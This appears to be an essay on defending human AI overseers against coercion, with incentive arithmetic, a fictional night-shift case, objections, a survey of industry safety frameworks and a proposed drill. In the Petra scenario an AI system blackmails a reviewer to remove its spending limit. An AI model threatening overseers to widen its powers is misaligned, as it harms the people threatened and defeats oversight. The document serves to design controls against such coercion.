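Other voting systems let people vote again and count only the last ballot. *VoteAgain* (2020) points out that this protects voters only if nobody can see which ballots the system discarded. An oversight team could adopt this more easily than it could adopt fake credentials, by letting overseers secretly withdraw an approval at any time during the hold.

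Secrecy about who refused also weakens the threat itself. Suppose that two people must approve a request, and the AI system learns only whether it succeeded. It carries out its threat with probability s if the request fails, and never if it succeeds. Let q be the chance that the other reviewer approves. A threatened overseer who refuses faces the penalty with probability s. One who yields faces it with probability s × (1 − q), because the colleague may still block the request. The gain from yielding is therefore

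(p_r − p_c) × L = s × q × L

In the earlier example, the frightened target saw a gain of 90 from yielding (s = 0.9 and L = 100) and a downside of 30. Suppose that 10 of those units come from knowingly signing something wrong, and the other 20 from the harm the action would do if it went ahead. If a colleague must also approve the action, and approves only one such request in ten, the gain drops to 9, while the expected downside is 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12. Refusing is now the better choice, even for someone just as frightened as before. This works only if the overseer understands the arrangement and the system cannot find out who refused.

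### A night shift with and without the rules

Petra, a fictional reviewer, works nights at a freight company whose AI system books transport and pays suppliers. At 2:10 a.m. the system asks her to remove its spending limit. It indicates that it knows something embarrassing about her and will reveal it unless she agrees within twenty minutes.

Without the rules, Petra can remove the limit by herself. A colleague is on duty in another building, but she thinks that asking for help would mean telling him what the system knows. She cannot tell whether it is bluffing. At 2:27 she approves the request. The log records a routine decision by an authorised reviewer, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. The system can now spend freely, and it can also threaten to reveal what she has just done.

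Under the rules, Petra stops replying and phones her colleague. She uses the agreed phrase, so she does not have to mention the secret. He blocks the system's outgoing messages and then shuts it down, both of which he can do alone. He checks the mail server's own records to see whether the system had access to anything about her or had already arranged for messages to go out. In the morning, a confidential adviser helps her decide whether to tell anyone before they hear it from somebody else.

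Suppose instead that Petra panics and approves the request at 2:27. The limit stays in place because no second person has approved the change and the hold lasts until the following afternoon. She can withdraw her approval after sleeping or talking to someone. The company has promised not to punish her for reporting what happened, so she has less reason to hide it.

The rules protect the company better than they protect Petra, because if the system has already passed the secret on, shutting it down will not make the secret private again. That is why limiting the system's access to personal data matters so much, and why support afterwards is necessary.

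### Objections

A hold can do harm in an emergency, such as a cyberattack in which a defensive AI system needs wider access within minutes. An emergency override would give a threatener something to demand, which is why Ontario forbids override codes. It is better to agree in advance on a short list of narrow emergency actions that expire automatically, and to have people carry out anything else themselves. Some delays will still do harm. An organisation that regularly needs to give its AI system new powers at night should employ more night staff.

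Stopping a system quickly can also be dangerous if a hospital or a power grid depends on it. Hospitals and grid operators need a safe fallback that staff have practised, or staff will be too afraid of causing harm to stop the system. If one person can stop the system alone, outsiders have a reason to threaten that person into doing so. This risk is usually worth accepting, because people can restart the system.

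An urgent warning from an AI system may be true. The rule still requires the overseer to end contact with the system, but the colleague who takes over should read the warning and check it against independent instruments or logs. Many true warnings call for stopping or restricting something, which one person can do at once. But the team has to accept that it will sometimes be too slow to act on a true warning that calls for giving the system more power immediately.

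Milgram's results on shared work suggest that second approvers may just agree with the first. A careless colleague also undoes the benefit of secrecy. If q rises to 0.9 in the example, the gain from yielding is 81 and the expected loss is only 28, so Petra's best choice is once again to yield. Managers can measure q by occasionally inserting harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse. If reviewers approve many of these, the team effectively has one overseer.

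People may also abuse a promise of secrecy. Someone could confess to fraud in the hope of immunity, or blame a careless approval on a threat that never happened. Logs that the AI system cannot alter would help expose invented threats. The promise should cover the act of reporting and private embarrassments, but not crimes or harm to others. These limits leave out the people with the most to hide, who may be the easiest to coerce. An organisation could still protect its decisions by letting anyone leave the approval rota without giving a reason.

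### What current safety frameworks cover

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for the most advanced models, does not directly address coercion of overseers by AI systems. It does list "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, including when a model targets "high-stakes decision-makers", a phrase that could easily describe overseers. But the definition refers to persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, and does not mention threats.

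The chapter also lists AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. It calls for training staff to recognise and report such threats. That training could cover what to do if a model threatens them. The chapter's example of protection from retaliation covers people who inform the authorities about systemic risks, but not a reviewer who tells a manager about an affair because a model has discovered it.

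OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more explicit about what a model might do, since its definition of losing control includes autonomous conduct that would count as extortion if a human did it. The framework requires approval from several people, among other controls, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also provides for staff screening and regular training. However, it has no procedure for when a model threatens an employee, and it describes OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory".

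OpenAI has made more progress on stopping systems quickly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process if its teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is a useful precedent because the process no longer keeps running if a frightened person does nothing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds that the company can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though somebody still has to give that order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes written safety documentation that covers operational practices and incident investigations, and a plan for threats against staff would fit there.

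Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses sabotage by AI systems at length and sets out plans to monitor human and AI insiders. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, choose between recipients for their report, and expect protection from retaliation. Anthropic (2026) has also expanded its reporting channels and given employees a way to make informal inquiries, which may suit a nervous employee better than a formal complaint. But these commitments concern breaches of the policy, and a threatened reviewer may have no breach to report.

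These companies may have unpublished internal instructions. The public documents already contain many of the necessary parts, and adding a paragraph on threats to staff would take very little work.

### A drill to measure yielding

An organisation could test the protocol on volunteers. They would consent in writing to a simulated AI system pressuring them at some point in the next three months and telling them some things that are untrue. The system would run in a copy of the real workplace software, where approvals have no effect.

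Participants in the drill need to believe that both refusing and approving a request could cause a loss, or the drill will measure only politeness. The simulated system could threaten to cancel part of a participant's bonus if they refuse its request, while approving it would appear to cancel a donation to charity. Participants would then weigh a loss to themselves against harm to others, as real overseers do. Afterwards, the organisers would pay the full bonus and donation whatever the participant decided.

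Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, would follow the protocol, and the other half would follow the organisation's usual procedures. Researchers would record who gave in and how long people took to contact a colleague. A few sessions should contain a true and urgent warning without a threat, to test whether the rules also make people ignore such warnings.

The drill should have firm ethical limits:

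- The threat never involves a real secret, a participant's family or their job.
- An independent ethics committee approves every message, and the system cannot improvise.
- A trained observer watches live and stops the session at the participant's request or at any sign of distress.
- The organisers explain everything immediately afterwards and offer support.
- Managers see only group totals, so the results cannot affect anyone's career.

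The last limit separates the drill from the "periodic personnel integrity testing" that the European Commission's chapter recommends for countering insider threats. Without this limit, people who feared for their jobs would have a good reason to hide how they responded, and the drill would add to the shame it is meant to reduce.

Showing that overseers rarely yield takes more people than most teams have. By the same calculation as for the two public refusals, putting the yield rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes enough refusals (n) to bring 0.95ⁿ down to 0.05:

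n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The organisation therefore needs 59 participants in a row to refuse. If one yields, it needs 93 participants to support the same conclusion. Testing six people ten times each would not be enough, because one person's responses are not independent.

Even a very good team would often fail this test, because overseers who yielded only 2% of the time would have about a 30% chance of refusing 59 times in a row. A more realistic aim is to compare the protocol with the usual procedures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yield rate from 30% to 15%, researchers would need roughly 120 people in each group, so several organisations would probably have to pool their results.

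Consent makes the drill ethical but less realistic. Volunteers who expect a simulated threat may resist more firmly than they would on an ordinary night, or yield more easily because they know nothing terrible can happen. Both groups know equally well that a drill is coming, so the difference between their yield rates is more reliable than either rate alone.
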